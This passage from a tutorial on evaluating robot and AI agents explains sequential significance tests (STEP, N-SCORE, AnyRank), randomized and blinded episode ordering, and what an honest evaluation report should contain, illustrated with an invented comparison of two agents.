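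This happens because each test is another chance for a lucky result to cross the threshold, and the evaluator stops at the first crossing without checking whether the lead would disappear with more episodes. A simple remedy is to test only the new episodes. Another is to plan two tests in advance, one halfway through and one at the end, and use a threshold of p < 0.025 for each. Evaluators who want to check the result after every pair need a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

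### STEP, for success or failure

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed such a test for robots, whose episodes are slow and need a person to reset the scene. They first confirmed that running Barnard's test after every trial pushed its false-positive rate above the 5% limit.

Their method, STEP, spreads the permitted 5% chance of a false stop over the evaluation. With a maximum of 50 pairs, the limit grows by 0.1 percentage points per pair. Before the first episode, the evaluator sets the error limit and the maximum number of pairs, and software lists the combinations of successes that will end the evaluation after each pair. It includes as many combinations as possible while keeping the cumulative chance of a false stop within the limit at that point, whatever success rate the two agents share. During the evaluation, the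 evaluator only has to check whether the current counts are on the list. If they never are, the comparison ends undecided.

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to recorded episodes to see when it would have stopped. The first three comparisons below used real robots and a 5% error limit, and the others used a simulator and a 1% limit.

| Comparison | Success rates | Pairs recorded | Pairs STEP needed |
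|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late checkpoint | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two models | 68% and 76% | 100 | undecided |
| Putting a spoon on a towel, two models | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket, same models | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, same models | 0% and 3.0% | 500 | 225 |

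On the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 pairs instead of 1,500, while two older sequential tests needed 554 and 578. When the difference is large, setting a generous maximum delays the decision only slightly. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 pairs for the towel task moved the decision from 19 pairs to 23. A small difference still takes many pairs to detect under any stopping rule. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a reliable decision on the carrot task would take about 500 pairs.

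STEP handles only success-or-failure outcomes, and it assumes that trials are independent draws from the same conditions. The towel comparison repeated five starting positions ten times each, so its result is most convincing for those five. STEP also uses only each agent's total number of successes, so starting both agents from the same positions doesn't make its comparison more precise.

### N-SCORE, for partial credit and continuous scores

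Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to any score with fixed limits. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence, X, that starts at 1. After each pair of episodes, with scores r₁ for the new agent and r₀ for the old one on a scale from 0 to 1, it updates the evidence:

new X = old X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)).

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts. The software may adjust it based on earlier results, but must set it before the next pair's results come in. The evaluator stops and declares the new agent better when X reaches 1 divided by the error limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5%.

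X behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1, can't go into debt, and bets on the new agent. If that agent is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's money doesn't grow on average and has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. That limit covers the whole sequence of bets, so checking X after every pair doesn't raise the chance above one in 20.

In the invented log, the 13 pairs with equal outcomes leave X unchanged. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each win multiplies X by 1.5 and the loss multiplies it by 0.5, so X ends at 1.5⁶ × 0.5 = 5.7. The limit of 20 guards only against false claims that A is better. To match the two-sided tests used earlier, X has to reach 40, which would take five more wins without a loss. The ordinary McNemar test would need only two more. This test needs three beyond that because it allows checking the result after every pair.

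N-SCORE also accepts A's returns once they are rescaled to between 0 and 1. The returns can't fall below −0.50 or rise above 0.99, so you can rescale them by adding 0.50 and dividing by 1.49. These limits have to come from the rules of the task, not from the lowest and highest returns observed. Like STEP, N-SCORE assumes that trials are independent.

Snyder and colleagues measured the savings using recorded episodes from the Toyota Research Institute. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) had compared robot models pretrained on hundreds of tasks with models trained on a single task. The reanalysis covers five tasks on real robots and five in simulation, and the counts include both models' episodes.

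| | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes recorded | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP, success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 388 | 1,488 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 286 | 598 |

Partial credit made the largest difference. In one simulated task, N-SCORE needed 38 pairs scored with partial credit, while STEP needed 154 pairs scored only as success or failure. An older sequential method that also accepts partial credit did about as well as N-SCORE, with 260 and 604 episodes. The percentages of episodes saved also depend on how many episodes Toyota had chosen to record, and each count comes from a single sequence of results. STEP is still the better choice when episodes are scored only as success or failure.

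On two of the real-robot tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, N-SCORE found that the pretrained model made more progress, but no test found a difference in success rate. A report should claim a difference only in the measure it tested, so a difference in progress should not be reported as a difference in success rate.

When there are several agents, sequential results can also determine which one to run next. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives each pair of agents a share of the permitted error. Once a pair is decided, its share passes to the undecided pairs, and the software favours the agents in those pairs when choosing what to run next. On four robot models, this needed about half as many episodes as a sequential test with a Bonferroni correction. With seven models and 2,450 episodes, *AnyRank* left several models tied. The benchmark's own leaderboard method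 ranked all seven, but changed the order when more data arrived.

With any of these methods, stopping early tends to exaggerate the true lead, because the evaluation stops when the observed lead happens to be large. It also leaves fewer failures to examine. If the size of the difference matters more than its direction, a fixed number of episodes is better.

A sequential test also assumes that trials are independent, so the order of episodes matters when testing software agents. If A and B played all their task 1 episodes first, the test might stop before they reached task 4. To support a claim about new tasks, the evaluator should use a new task for each pair of episodes. If the claim is about a fixed set of tasks, the evaluator should at least shuffle the order.

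### Blind evaluation in random order

Running episodes in random order spreads outages across tasks and also protects comparisons between agents. If all of agent A's episodes run on Monday and all of agent B's on Tuesday, a slower server on Tuesday makes B look worse. Running more episodes each day wouldn't help, because the slower server would affect all of B's episodes.

To prevent this, Barreiros and colleagues divided their 1,800 real-robot episodes into bundles, each with one starting arrangement of the objects. Every model attempted that arrangement once, in random order, before the operator moved on to the next, so changes in lighting affected all the models about equally. To restore the scene between attempts, the operator matched the live camera picture to an image of the intended arrangement. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses the same design and lists wear on the robot and the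 operator's attention as other things that drift.

Such changes can be larger than the differences under study. In the robot evaluation described earlier, Arkhangelskiy found that moving the camera relative to a bin changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between the two leading models.

The Toyota operators also didn't know which model was running. This *blinding* matters because people make many small decisions during an evaluation. On the real robots, the operator decided when to end an attempt, and might have given more time to a model they expected to succeed. Operators also filled in a checklist for each episode. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 episodes and disagreed with 2.3% of the success labels and 6.3% of the checklist answers. Errors at that rate do little harm if they affect all models equally, but could create a false difference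 if they favoured one.

*Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) leaves fewer decisions to the operator. Software gives the models aliases, shuffles the queue and chooses which model runs next. Operators take breaks between groups of models to limit fatigue.

With language-model agents, a program usually runs and scores the episodes, but people still decide which crashes to rerun, which answers the scorer wrongly rejected and which episodes to exclude. They should decide without knowing which agent produced the episode, though an agent's writing style can sometimes reveal it. Randomizing the order of the episodes is easier. For A and B, the evaluator would shuffle the 20 matched pairs, toss a coin to decide which agent goes first in each, and record the start times.

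### What a report should contain

Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers on robot models and found that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests, and that 10 to 20 trials per condition were typical. Much of the missing information would fit in a short table, like this one for the invented log.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Counts | A: 14 of 20 (70%). B: 9 of 20 (45%). |
| Tasks and repeats | Four tasks, five starting conditions each, one episode per agent and start |
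| Training | One training run; how the evaluator chose the checkpoint |
| Limits | 50 steps; whether the agents knew this |
| Endings | A: 14 successes, 2 wrong answers, 4 truncated. The same for B. |
| Interval for A | 53% to 87% on these four tasks; 15% to 100% on similar new tasks; excludes variation between training runs |
| Comparison | A against B on success rate, McNemar's test, p = 0.125; whether planned before the results; any others tried |
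| Exclusions | The number of episodes removed, the reasons, and whether anyone had seen the scores |

Readers can use the counts to calculate their own intervals, and they can see from the wording of each reported interval what it covers. Barreiros and colleagues state that their uncertainty estimates apply to individual checkpoints and leave out the randomness of training. They also say that their correction for multiple comparisons applies within each task, not across all the tasks in a chart.

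Evaluators should fix their plan in advance, including the stopping rule, as in a follow-up on a single task. They can still explore the results afterwards but should label any findings as exploratory. If they used a sequential test, they should report the maximum number of episodes as well as the number played, and list undecided comparisons alongside the decided ones.

Exclusions need the most detail because they are an easy way to improve a score, even unintentionally. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), each block of trials had one instruction and one arrangement of objects. Before scoring, the evaluators dropped five blocks because they couldn't reproduce the arrangements reliably, which left 28 blocks with 420 trials in total. The paper discloses that two of the five models were added later and tested on most blocks in separate sessions. Readers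 can therefore see that random order protects some comparisons better than others.

A report should be just as open about mistakes. After their evaluation, Barreiros and colleagues found that a programming error had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. Repeating the real-robot trials would have cost too much, so they reported the error and measured its effect in a smaller simulation. The difference was small under normal conditions, but the corrected model did better under unfamiliar ones.

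Even with a complete table, one sentence in the summary can claim too much. For the invented log, such a sentence might be:

> Our training method raises the agent's success rate from 45% to 70%.

The data support this version:

> After one training run, the agent succeeded in 14 of 20 episodes on four tasks, up from 9 of 20 before training. The 25-point difference (95% interval for these tasks: −1 to 46 points) was not statistically significant (exact McNemar test, p = 0.125).
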